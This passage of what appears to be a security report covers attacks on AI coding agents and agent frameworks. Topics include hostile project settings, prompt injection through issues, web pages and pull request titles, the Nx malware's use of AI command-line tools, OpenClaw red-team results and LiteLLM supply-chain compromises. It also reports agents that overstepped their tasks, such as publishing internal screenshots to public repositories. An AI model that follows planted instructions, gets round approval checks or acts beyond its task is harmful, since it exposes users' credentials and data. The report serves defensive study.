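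An assistant can misuse this access even when nobody attacks it. In September 2026, the security firm Glow reported finding more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations in public GitHub repositories. According to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026), developers had asked their agents to show reviewers that visual changes worked. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images until September 1, so the agents created public repositories for the screenshots, usually under the developers' personal accounts. One agent published a utility company's billing records this way after a developer asked it to check a fix to a billing screen.

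The agents could create public repositories with the developers' own GitHub logins, so they needed no stolen credentials. Glow sells software to prevent such actions and has not published how it counted the images, but it reproduced the behavior in its lab with Claude Code and a harmless test project.

### Project files that start commands

A repository often holds settings for development tools alongside a project's code and history. Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file in the project so that everyone on a team shares them. Anyone who can change the project can also change that file. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security firm Check Point describe three ways they exploited this.

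The researchers first examined hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as after each file edit. They added a hook that ran at startup. Claude Code displayed a prompt to confirm that they trusted the folder, and its wording suggested that nothing would be executed without permission. When they accepted, the hook ran without further confirmation. In response, Anthropic made the warning clearer in August 2025.

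A project can also list tool servers for Claude Code to start. Claude Code asked for consent first, but a project setting could approve the servers in advance, so an attacker could put the command that starts a server and its approval in the same repository. When researchers tested this, the command ran before they could read the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in September 2025.

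The third attack could steal a user's API key without running a command. A project setting could redirect Claude Code's model calls to an attacker's server. According to Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), Claude Code made requests before it showed the trust prompt, so the server could receive the key. The Hacker News (2026) lists the severity as 5.3 and the fixed version as 2.0.65. The score seems low for what the key could expose. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key gave access to files that other developers had uploaded to a shared workspace. Anthropic's service blocked downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by having Claude copy them.

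After these fixes, Claude Code was supposed to wait for the user's answer. In September 2026, however, Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven command-line agents, all involving the settings of Git, which tracks changes to code. One setting, core.fsmonitor, names a helper command that speeds up the search for changed files. Git reads this setting from a hidden folder inside the project. The agents ran Git in the background to check for changed files, and Git ran whatever command the setting named.

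OpenAI disclosed the same kind of flaw in Codex that day. According to the description in Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, the helper ran outside Codex's sandbox, with the user's privileges and without an approval prompt. An ordinary Git clone does not copy this setting, so an attacker has to deliver the project with its hidden folder intact, for example in an archive or on a shared drive.

Four of the eight flaws Manifold found were still open at publication, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). They affected Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and one command in Claude Code. The code editor VS Code had fixed the problem in 2021, as paddo (2026) points out in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running the Git check before the trust prompt, but Manifold found the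 same behavior in a version released in June 2026. Anthropic fixed it again within three releases. Disabling the setting for every background Git command would probably be a more lasting fix than moving one check, since a later update can add another check before the prompt.

Even when a trust prompt appears in time, accepting it permits a great deal. Datadog Security Labs found that when a developer opens a trusted project, Codex immediately starts a local tool server defined in that project, whether or not anyone uses the server. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that trust persists when the project's files change, so an attacker can add a command after the developer has approved the folder. OpenAI closed Mindgard's report as informational, and Google called the behavior intended.

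The companies have a point, because developers who trust a project normally run its code anyway when they build or test it. But a developer who downloads an update may only want to read it and may not expect the assistant to run a new command at startup. The assistant could ask again only when a setting that starts programs has changed, which would add few prompts.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a real attack, the Miasma worm of June 2026, which planted the same malicious program in configuration files for seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code.

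### Issues, web pages and code comments

An attacker can also write text for the model to read, without changing any settings. To fix a bug, an assistant may need to read an issue report, code comments, a web page and error messages, any of which an outsider may have written.

Researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security program, built a repository that contained no malicious code, so a scan of its files would have missed the attack. They stored the harmful command in a DNS record, part of the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* that Claude Code ran the command while trying to fix an error. The command opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine.

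Many assistants now include a browser, which they can use to test the websites they build. Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, reports vulnerabilities in the built-in browsers of Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Malicious pages could exploit these flaws to steal credentials and read local files, and could also get agents to disable their own safeguards. The same page opened in an ordinary browser would not normally have a path to a program with shell access.

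### Mistakes in the approval rules

Few developers want to approve every command, so assistants run some without asking. The software has to decide from a command's text whether it is safe to run. This is hard because a command's effect can depend on earlier commands and on the machine's settings.

Cursor lets users keep a list of commands it may run without approval. According to *The Agent Security Paradox* (2026), Cursor also trusted certain commands built into the shell, including ones that set environment variables. An attacker whose text reached the model could make the agent change a variable without asking the user. Some variables determine which other programs a command starts, so a command the user had good reason to approve could then run the attacker's code. Cursor fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-22708, in January 2026.

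A flaw in Codex shows how an attacker can combine planted instructions, a faulty approval rule and a configuration file. OpenAI's description, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591*, implies the following sequence:

1. A developer opens a repository that an attacker has prepared, and Codex follows the instructions in it.
2. Codex runs a Git command that writes to a file, without asking for approval.
3. The command changes Codex's own configuration, if the file permissions allow it.
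4. When Codex next loads that configuration, it starts the attacker's tool server, which runs with the developer's privileges.

On macOS and Linux, the attack also requires PowerShell, which users have to install separately. The default sandbox on these systems can block the third step, because the flaw bypassed the approval rule but not the limits on where Codex could write.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited five popular open-source agents, Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code, with a tool that traces paths from outside input to sensitive operations, then runs the agent to test whether an attack along each path works. The audit confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which had CVE numbers when the paper came out. In one of Aider's modes, a model plans a change and passes the plan to a second model, which edits the files. Aider's code switched off a protective check on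 the plan before the second model acted on it.

### The Nx attack

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool with about six million installs a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the maintainers' account, traces the break-in to an automated check on GitHub. The check examined the titles of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and inserted each title into a shell command. An attacker opened a pull request whose title contained commands, and GitHub's build system ran them.

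The check ran with the Nx project's permissions, even though an outsider had triggered it. The project still used an old GitHub default that gave such checks a token with write access. The attacker used that token to replace a script and start the project's publishing process. That process ran the altered script and exposed the token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. Snyk estimates that Claude Code generated the contribution that introduced the vulnerable check.

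The malicious packages ran a script on each machine that installed them. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* lists the script's targets, including GitHub and npm tokens, private keys, environment variable files and cryptocurrency wallet files. If the script found the command-line tools for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, it prompted them to search for this data. Hive Pro reports that the script ran them with options that bypass the usual permission requests, such as one to trust all tools. The script then used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's name and upload the results.

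The AI tools let the attackers run a flexible search without programming it in detail. They gave the malware no new access, because the script already ran under the developer's account. Kurmi (2025), of the security firm StepSecurity, calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools this way.

The packages were available for four hours according to Strumpflohner, and for just over five according to Kurmi. Hive Pro reports more than 6,700 exposed private repositories and leaked data from over 1,700 users. These figures cover the whole attack, so they don't measure how much the AI tools found. Many of the stolen tokens worked for days afterwards. Nx has since stopped using stored npm tokens for publishing. A maintainer must now approve each release using two-factor authentication, and automated runs for outside contributors also need approval.

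### Assistants in automated build systems

In the Nx attack, an ordinary shell ran the malicious title. Many projects now expose AI assistants to outside text in a similar way. The build system starts an assistant whenever somebody opens a pull request or reports an issue, and gives it the text to review. It may also give the assistant a model-provider key and a token for posting comments or changing code. Outside contributors can then send text to an assistant that holds the project's credentials, often before anyone at the project has read it.

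In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan showed that instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments could make Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent leak API keys and tokens (VPNCentral, *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*). The attacker does not need a server to collect these credentials, because the assistant can post them in a comment or save them in a code change.

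The Nx developers could have prevented their flaw by making the shell treat the title as data. No technique reliably makes a model do the same, and a review assistant has to read the title to do its job. It is safer for a job with no valuable credentials to read outsiders' text and for a separate job to make approved changes.

Assistants can also have the older kind of flaw. LucidShark's *When a Git Branch Name Becomes a Weapon* reports that the security firm BeyondTrust found a specially written branch name could make Codex run commands and send out the user's GitHub token. OpenAI patched the flaw on February 5, 2026.

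### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source personal agent. Users typically leave it running so they can send it tasks from chat services such as Slack. A central process, which OpenClaw calls the gateway, receives the messages and passes them to a model from the user's chosen provider. This gateway is not a model gateway like LiteLLM. The model can request tools that run shell commands or read, write and edit files. The owner manages the agent through a browser app, which logs in to the gateway with a stored token.

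A coding assistant often has a developer watching it, but OpenClaw may receive an email or chat message while its owner is asleep. It also has access to both personal accounts and a shell, and users can add skills written by strangers. Some of those skills are malicious.

### The token-theft flaw

Early versions of the browser app had a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let a link specify which gateway to connect to. The app connected as soon as the page loaded and sent the stored token without checking the address, so an attacker only had to get the owner to open a link that named the attacker's server. With the token, the attacker could log in to the owner's gateway, change its sandbox and tool restrictions, and run commands.

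As with Langflow, an attacker could get into an OpenClaw gateway through the owner's browser even if the gateway accepted connections only from the same machine, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). An internet scan for exposed gateways would therefore miss many installations vulnerable to this attack.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in late January with version 2026.1.29. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation at the time, although researchers had shown that a malicious page could take over a gateway within milliseconds.

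Another attack through the browser followed in August. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a package for running OpenClaw, left a local model server open to requests from websites. Waqas (2026) reports in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that a malicious page could alter the template the server applies to the model's input to plant lasting instructions in the agent.

### Testing OpenClaw with hostile requests

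*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw on 47 hostile scenarios with each of six models. The scenarios included encoded commands, attempts to leave the agent's working folder, instructions hidden in files, and requests for administrator rights. Each lasted up to three conversation turns.

The researchers ran every scenario twice, once with OpenClaw alone and once with a defensive layer they had built. The layer checked each tool call against a list of safe commands and a set of patterns for dangerous ones, looked for disguised intent, and held riskier calls for human approval.

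| Model | Attacks stopped by OpenClaw alone, out of 47 | Attacks stopped with the added layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 (83%) | 43 (91%) |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 (68%) | 34 (72%) |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 (49%) | 31 (66%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 (28%) | 15 (32%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (23%) | 12 (26%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 (17%) | 9 (19%) |

The choice of model made far more difference than the added layer. Without the layer, 156 of the 282 attacks succeeded, and the layer stopped only 18 of those. In one scenario, the agent was asked to summarize a file that contained hidden instructions to send out the machine's environment variables. Claude and Qwen refused to follow the instructions with or without the layer, while Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed them even with the layer on.

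Shan and colleagues emphasize that OpenClaw stopped only 17% of sandbox escape attempts on average. This figure comes from three scenarios, and in the tests of OpenClaw alone, the "sandbox" was a designated folder. The researchers logged commands that went outside it but deliberately did not block them. The result therefore shows that models rarely refuse to open a file because of its location, which is unsurprising since many such requests are legitimate. It does not measure how well a container or another barrier enforced by the operating system would prevent escapes.

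The study also leaves tests with real people approving commands to future work, so the results for the added layer don't show how often a tired or hurried owner would approve an attack. It also excludes flaws in OpenClaw's own code. Even a model that refused all 47 requests would not have protected against CVE-2026-25253, because the browser app sent the token without involving the model.

### Later fixes to OpenClaw

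The security firm Trail of Bits later examined OpenClaw's code, using Codex to assist its researchers. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them high severity and none critical. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed all the actionable ones in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

Several of the flaws had similar causes. Permissions did not always carry over from one step of a task to the next. In other cases, OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on another. A long-running task could keep using access that the owner had since revoked, so the auditors recommended rechecking permissions while a task runs.

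These checks matter more now that several people can share an agent. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, added shared cloud sessions. The release also added a credential store and a sandbox for untrusted code. *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a report in The Register, notes that OpenClaw does not encrypt the stored credentials and leaves the sandbox off by default. The sandbox setting is probably the more serious weakness. As in workflow builders, encryption would do little against an intruder who can already run commands where the credentials are stored, but a sandbox could keep untrusted code away from them.

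On September 26, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another high-severity flaw, a missing authorization check in OpenClaw's Slack component.

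## Compromised packages, extensions and skills

Most of the code in an agent system comes from outside the company that runs it. Developers install libraries, editor extensions, tool servers and skills, and many of these bring in further packages that nobody on the team chose. Each component runs with the permissions of its host unless it is isolated. A library can read the agent runtime's environment variables, and an extension can usually open any file the developer can. An attacker who gets malicious code into one of these components doesn't need a flaw in the agent system, because the system's owner installs the code.

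### Malicious code and malicious instructions

A skill can also do harm without any malicious code. Suppose a skill for handling invoices tells the agent, in plain English, to send a copy of each month's accounts to a backup address. An ordinary malware scanner looks for known malicious programs and suspicious operations in code, and this file has neither. The same instruction could appear in a legitimate skill that makes backups. To tell the two skills apart, a reviewer has to know what the skill is for and who controls the address. Another model can help, but an attacker can write the text to mislead that model.

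The worst attacks on packages in 2026 used malicious code, which runs regardless of how the model responds. Malicious instructions work only if the model follows them.

### The March 2026 LiteLLM compromise

Attackers published two malicious versions of the model gateway LiteLLM on March 24, 2026, without changing its public source code. They got in through its build system, the automated jobs that test the software and prepare releases. The company behind LiteLLM explains the first two steps of the attack in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) and the rest in its incident report.

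1. The build system ran Trivy, an open-source security scanner. The developers had not fixed the scanner's version, and a compromised copy ran during a scan.

2. All the build jobs shared one environment, which held LiteLLM's publishing credentials as environment variables. The scanner didn't need these credentials but could read them. They included a token for PyPI, the registry from which developers install Python packages.

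3. The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* dates version 1.82.8 to 10:52.

4. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway's server file. Version 1.82.8 added a file ending in .pth. Python reads such files whenever it starts and executes certain lines in them, so installing the package was enough, as Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, points out.

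5. The code searched the machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

The maintainers present the first two steps as their understanding, not as proven. They also suggested in their incident report that someone might have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) also attributes the token's exposure to Trivy.

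The packages were probably available for longer than the maintainers' estimate of about 40 minutes, which would have ended at 11:19. According to Integrity360, researchers at FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, discovered it at 11:48. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours, until PyPI quarantined the package at about 13:38. The maintainers themselves advise anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 that day to check their version.

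FutureSearch noticed the attack because a bug made the malware keep starting new processes until the machine crashed. According to Integrity360, the attackers then tried to suppress the public report on GitHub by flooding it with automated comments and using compromised maintainer accounts to close it.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day, or roughly 425,000 in three hours, but many of those would have been requests for older versions. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

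Snyk attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, cites the journalist Andy Greenberg's description of the group's method. The group plants malware in a tool that programmers use, steals credentials from those who install it, and uses the credentials to publish malicious versions of those programmers' own tools. LiteLLM's developers ran a compromised tool, and LiteLLM was then compromised too.

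In August 2026, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offenses over their alleged membership in TeamPCP. Police estimate that the group's campaign compromised more than 1,000 organizations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). Those totals cover all the group's attacks and don't separate out LiteLLM. Some of the businesses later faced extortion, according to an FBI advisory cited in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026).

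### LiteLLM 1.107.0

The October attack on LiteLLM began with the master key that its staff had exposed in May and never revoked. The key gave access to an experimental platform where agents proposed code changes. The platform needed access to GitHub, and someone had given it a token from the account that owned LiteLLM's GitHub organization. Jensen and Wang write that nobody had narrowed the token's permissions. An agent that only needed to propose changes could therefore have done anything the owner could.

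The attackers took this token on October 10. They used it to run build jobs that sent out other secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. They then tried to make the release system fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository, but could not get the change approved. So they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change. On October 21 they started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

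LiteLLM's own release system then built and signed the malicious version. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that this version contained two programs, one to steal credentials and one to let the attackers back in. Both ran whenever Python started. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the targets, which included browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database.

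The maintainers noticed shortly before 13:00 UTC, more than an hour after publication. PyPI stopped offering the version at 13:23, but the malicious Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the maintainers had to wake the people with access to that registry.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

On November 17, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python package for building agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that the first, 1.26.1, had no matching release in Microsoft's code repository and lacked a file that normally accompanies a release. The attacker therefore probably uploaded it directly to PyPI. As of November 22, Microsoft had not explained how the attacker did this, according to *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (KBY Technologies, 2026).

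The second version appeared 33 minutes after the first, with the same payload under different file names, so a search for the first version's file names would have missed it. KBY Technologies reports that the first version had been withdrawn before the second appeared, so removing it did not stop the attacker from publishing another.

The malware mainly targeted build systems and Microsoft's Azure cloud. It copied stored credentials and also requested new ones from Azure for the machine it was running on. Replacing the stored credentials does not invalidate the new ones, as the security firm SafeDep warns in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). It isn't clear that the requests worked. KBY Technologies cites a finding by the security firm JFrog that one of them, to Azure DevOps, was malformed and would have failed.

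The attacker collected the results through a free account on a public website for testing web requests, which limited the damage. Read confirmed that the account captured at most 50 submissions, though each could contain many working credentials.

| | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 24, 2026 | October 21, 2026 | November 17, 2026 |
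| Entry point | Publishing token, apparently stolen through a compromised scanner | GitHub tokens, the first stolen from an agent platform | Unconfirmed |
| What started the code | Loading the gateway's server file (1.82.7) or, in 1.82.8, also any start of Python | Any start of Python | Any start of Python |
| Main secrets sought | SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords | The same kinds of cloud and SSH credentials, plus browser passwords, AI tool tokens and model-provider keys | Azure and build-system credentials, including newly issued tokens |
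| Time on PyPI | About 3 hours | About 1 hour 45 minutes | 45 to 55 minutes for both |

Malware that starts whenever Python starts can run again during cleanup. JFrog found that running Python's usual uninstall command on the malicious agent-framework package would start the credential stealer again. For LiteLLM 1.107.0, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, advises deleting the malicious files before installing a clean version.

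### Malicious skills in public registries

Users get skills through registries such as SkillsMP and ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues studied a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP. Most of the problems they found were accidental credential leaks, but 83 skills, about 0.5% of the sample, were malicious. If the rest of SkillsMP was similar, the marketplace held about 830 malicious skills, give or take roughly 180 from sampling error alone.

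The true number is probably higher. Chen and colleagues were looking for exposed credentials, so their filters could have dropped a skill that deletes files or sends out documents without accessing a password. A skill that waits for a particular date could also have behaved normally in all six test runs. The figure doesn't apply to ClawHub, where different people publish skills for a different agent.

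Reviewers cleared 64% of the skills that had behaved suspiciously in the tests, so a registry that blocked every flagged skill would mostly block legitimate ones. Sending the flagged skills to reviewers instead would produce about 14,000 cases across the full marketplace, not counting updates. Automated tests can narrow the search, but somebody still has to compare what each skill does with its description.

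### Pinned versions and signed releases

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version to install, so that a new release can't be installed unnoticed. A stricter form also records the file's hash and rejects any file that doesn't match it. In March, pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, and a pinned version of Trivy might have prevented the attack. In October, anyone who fetched the Docker image labeled "latest" during the attack got the malicious one, because such labels point to whatever the publisher released last. A company that pins its own packages but not its build tools can still be attacked through those tools, the route apparently used in March.

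A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after the March attack and planned to replace its stored publishing tokens with short-lived credentials. Signatures would help against an attacker who has stolen only a publishing token, if users check them. They gave no protection in October because LiteLLM's own system signed the malicious release.

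A registry's verified-publisher mark has the same limit. SANS (2026), a security training organization, notes in its account of a different attack that a publisher's account can be legitimate even when a particular release is not.

### Review before publication

LiteLLM's approval rules stopped the attackers' first attempt to change the release system, but ultimately failed because the owner's token could be used to switch them off. A review rule is much stronger if no single account can both publish a release and remove the rule, or if the final approval happens somewhere a stolen token doesn't work. LiteLLM had such a safeguard, an approval account locked to a physical device in its office, but had relaxed the requirement earlier that week.

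Skills, like tool descriptions, need review again whenever they change, because an attacker can add harmful instructions after approval.

### Waiting and patching

A simple defense is to wait before installing new releases. PyPI stopped offering all five malicious versions within about three hours, so a company that waited a day would have avoided them. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned a waiting period for its own dependencies. Waiting only works if somebody else examines the release in the meantime. Security firms now do much of this work, so the defense doesn't depend entirely on other customers getting infected first. But no practical delay would protect against malware that stays hidden for a month.

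Waiting to install a new release is dangerous when it fixes a flaw that attackers are about to exploit. The first attempts against LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw came about 36 hours after a public database indexed the advisory. A company that began a seven-day wait when the advisory was indexed would have been open to attack for five and a half days after those first attempts. A one-day wait would have ended before them, but attacks on Langflow's public-workflow flaw began after 20 hours.

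A better policy is to delay routine updates but install urgent security fixes sooner, after a manual check. The check should confirm that a published advisory names the version and that the project's repository contains a matching release. It would have caught agent-framework 1.26.1, which had no matching release in Microsoft's repository. During the check, the company can take the vulnerable server off the internet, which often protects it without an update.

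Publishers face the same conflict. LiteLLM wanted to release bug fixes more often, so it had relaxed its approval requirement to let any two engineers start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang believe the attackers could have used the owner's token to remove the requirement anyway, but doing so would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

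## How threats to the software differ from threats to the model

Two questions help separate attacks on the software from attacks on the model. Would a model that never followed a hostile instruction have prevented the attack? Would correct software with minimal permissions have prevented it, or at least contained the damage? All four combinations of answers occur, and who needs to fix the problem depends on the combination.

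| Attack | Would a resistant model prevent it? | Would correct software prevent or contain it? | Who can repair it | How to test the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger sends code to an open endpoint | No | Yes | The software's developer, then each operator who installs the fix | Repeat the request |
| An email makes an agent call a tool | Yes | Yes | The model provider, the software's developer or the operator | Attack the model many times, or send the software a harmful tool call directly |
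| A user gets a chatbot to write something it should refuse | Yes | No | The model provider | Attack the model many times and count |
| A false statement in an agent's notes leads to a wrong answer | No | No | The operator, by checking important facts elsewhere | Compare answers with and without the false note |

Langflow's open endpoints ran Python code sent by strangers without calling a model. Testing a fix for this kind of flaw is simple in principle, because a request that ran code on the old version must fail every time on the new one. The tests need more than one request, since attackers can often reach the same flaw by several routes. To cover these routes in their tests for repairs, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, wrote variations on each known attack and kept the ones that worked on the vulnerable version and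 failed on the fixed one.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. If a chatbot has no tools, the result is only text, so the operator can't limit the harm by removing permissions. The operator can add a filter or switch models, but only someone who can retrain the model can make it more resistant. The software must still display the text safely. If a web page treats the model's answer as part of its own code, it may run a script that the attacker got the model to write, and the software is then also at fault.

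A single test can't show that a model resists hostile instructions, because the model's answers vary and attackers can reword their requests. Suppose a provider attacks its own model 300 times and every attack fails. If each attack has the same independent chance of success, the provider can be 95% confident that this chance is below about 1%. That may still be too high, because even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who sends 500 emails has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

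If an attacker plants text instructing an agent to call a tool, the model can ignore the instruction, or the runtime can refuse the call. The runtime is easier to test because the tester can assume that the model has already failed. Ma and colleagues did this by feeding the software fixed harmful outputs instead of asking a model to produce them. A fix that blocks those outputs works with any model, though it may miss outputs nobody thought to test.

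Some attacks get past the defenses of both the model and the software. Suppose the invoice agent keeps notes, and a fraudster emails it to say that Halden Paper has changed banks. The email contains a false claim but no instruction. The agent saves the claim, and when an employee asks a month later which account to pay, it gives the fraudster's. The model has obeyed only the employee, and the runtime has used only the permissions the job requires. The company can prevent the loss by phoning the supplier to confirm new bank details. Software that records the source of each note would help the employee judge the answer, but it can't establish whether the note is true. If the fraudster had broken into the agent's storage to plant the note, the attack would have exploited an ordinary software flaw.

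### Prompt injection as misuse of authority

Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a credential. Dehghantanha classes this as privilege escalation, because the agent takes actions the attacker could not take directly.

The harm therefore depends more on what the agent is allowed to do than on the planted text. A chatbot that can only summarize web pages can't carry out an instruction to delete the customer records, but an agent with write access to the database could.

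Cleanup after a prompt injection differs from cleanup after credential theft. If the injection exposed no credentials, changing the database password achieves little, because the agent will receive the new password and may read the email containing the injection again. The company has to remove the injected text, narrow the agent's access or add a check before the agent acts.

*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that was stopped by adding a check to the software, without changing the model. An agent read a project summary containing a planted request, supposedly from an administrator, to open a protected file. The agent passed the request to a second agent that could read files. Without the check, the second agent opened the file and put its contents in the final report. When the software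 verified whether the first agent had the right to delegate this action, the attack failed. The results were the same on all four frameworks tested.

### Four frameworks at seven boundaries

That experiment was one of twelve that Lazer and colleagues published in November 2026. They tested LangChain, LangGraph, OpenClaw and AutoGen, a framework in which several agents work together. The tests covered seven trust boundaries: where users' requests and outside content reach the model, and where the agent reaches its tools, files, shell, memory and other agents. They used the same model throughout and counted an attack as successful only if the unauthorized effect occurred.

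| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Instruction to read a secret file, in the user's message or in a document (two experiments) | Three of four wordings failed everywhere. The fourth worked on all but AutoGen. |
| Reading a secret through a chain of available tools | Worked on all four |
| Shell commands to delete a folder | Caused no damage on any |
| Encoded instruction passed to a component with more privileges | Worked on three, partly on LangChain |
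| File link redirected after the software had checked it | Worked on all four |
| File path leading outside the permitted folder | Blocked on all four |
| Reverse shell requested through a planning agent | Blocked on all four |
| Forged authority in messages between agents (two experiments) | Worked on all four without a check, on none with one |
| False claims planted in the conversation | The agents repeated them in 67% to 93% of answers |
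| False records planted in long-term memory | The agents repeated them in 45% to 49% of answers |

The wording that worked presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary. Cruder attempts, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, all failed. The successful wording got the agents to open the file, but none of them put the secret in its answer.

In the deletion test, the model behind LangChain's agent accepted the malicious instructions, but the software's approval step stopped the commands before they ran. In the case of the redirected link, the fault was in the software. The agent had permission to read the report it asked for, but someone changed the link after the software checked it and before the file was read. Even a model that never followed hostile instructions would have made the same request.

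The false claims most closely resemble the fraudulent bank details. No framework repeated the claims in a control test without planted text, so the planted text caused the errors. The long-term memory results are weaker evidence because the assistants performed poorly even without an attacker, with only 24% to 33% accuracy on clean questions.

All the experiments used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Current models might well resist the wording that fooled it, but the link check would still be flawed with a better model. For most attacks, the paper reports an outcome for each framework rather than a success rate over many attempts. The researchers also wrote some of the protections knowing which attacks would follow. Their results show that these protections can work, but not that any of the frameworks is safe as installed.

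### Flowise CVE-2026-70477

In Flowise, the workflow builder, a node called CSV Agent answered questions about a spreadsheet. The node had a flaw that involved a failure of the model followed by two failures of the software. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) warns that an attacker could exploit it without logging in. Corgea's *Flowise* reproduces the initiative's fuller analysis, which describes the following sequence:

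1. A visitor sends a question to a chatbot that uses the node.
2. Flowise reads the names and data types of the spreadsheet's columns. It puts them into a prompt with the visitor's question and asks the model to write Python code that will find the answer.
3. Instructions in the question get the model to write a malicious program instead.
4. Flowise compares the program with a blocklist, a set of forbidden text patterns. The program passes because it expresses the forbidden operations in other ways.
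5. Flowise runs the program in Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside JavaScript software. Flowise had not isolated Pyodide from the operating system, so the program can do whatever the Flowise server's account can do.

A model that ignored the planted instructions would have stopped this attack at the third step, and a sandbox without access to the server's files, network or credentials would have contained it at the fifth. Flowise relied on the blocklist, and Dre Cura of Trend Micro, who found the flaw, demonstrated eight ways past it. The attacker might need several attempts, depending on the model.

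An attacker with an account could also exploit the same flaw without a model, by setting up a workflow and giving their own server's address as the model's. That server would then return the malicious program directly, so the software would have needed fixing even if the model had been perfect.

Another flaw in the same node, CVE-2026-69264, involved no planted instructions either. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports in *CVE-2026-69264* that a user with permission to edit workflows could hide code in the node's file setting, which Flowise did not check. Any later request to that workflow, even from someone without an account, would run the code.

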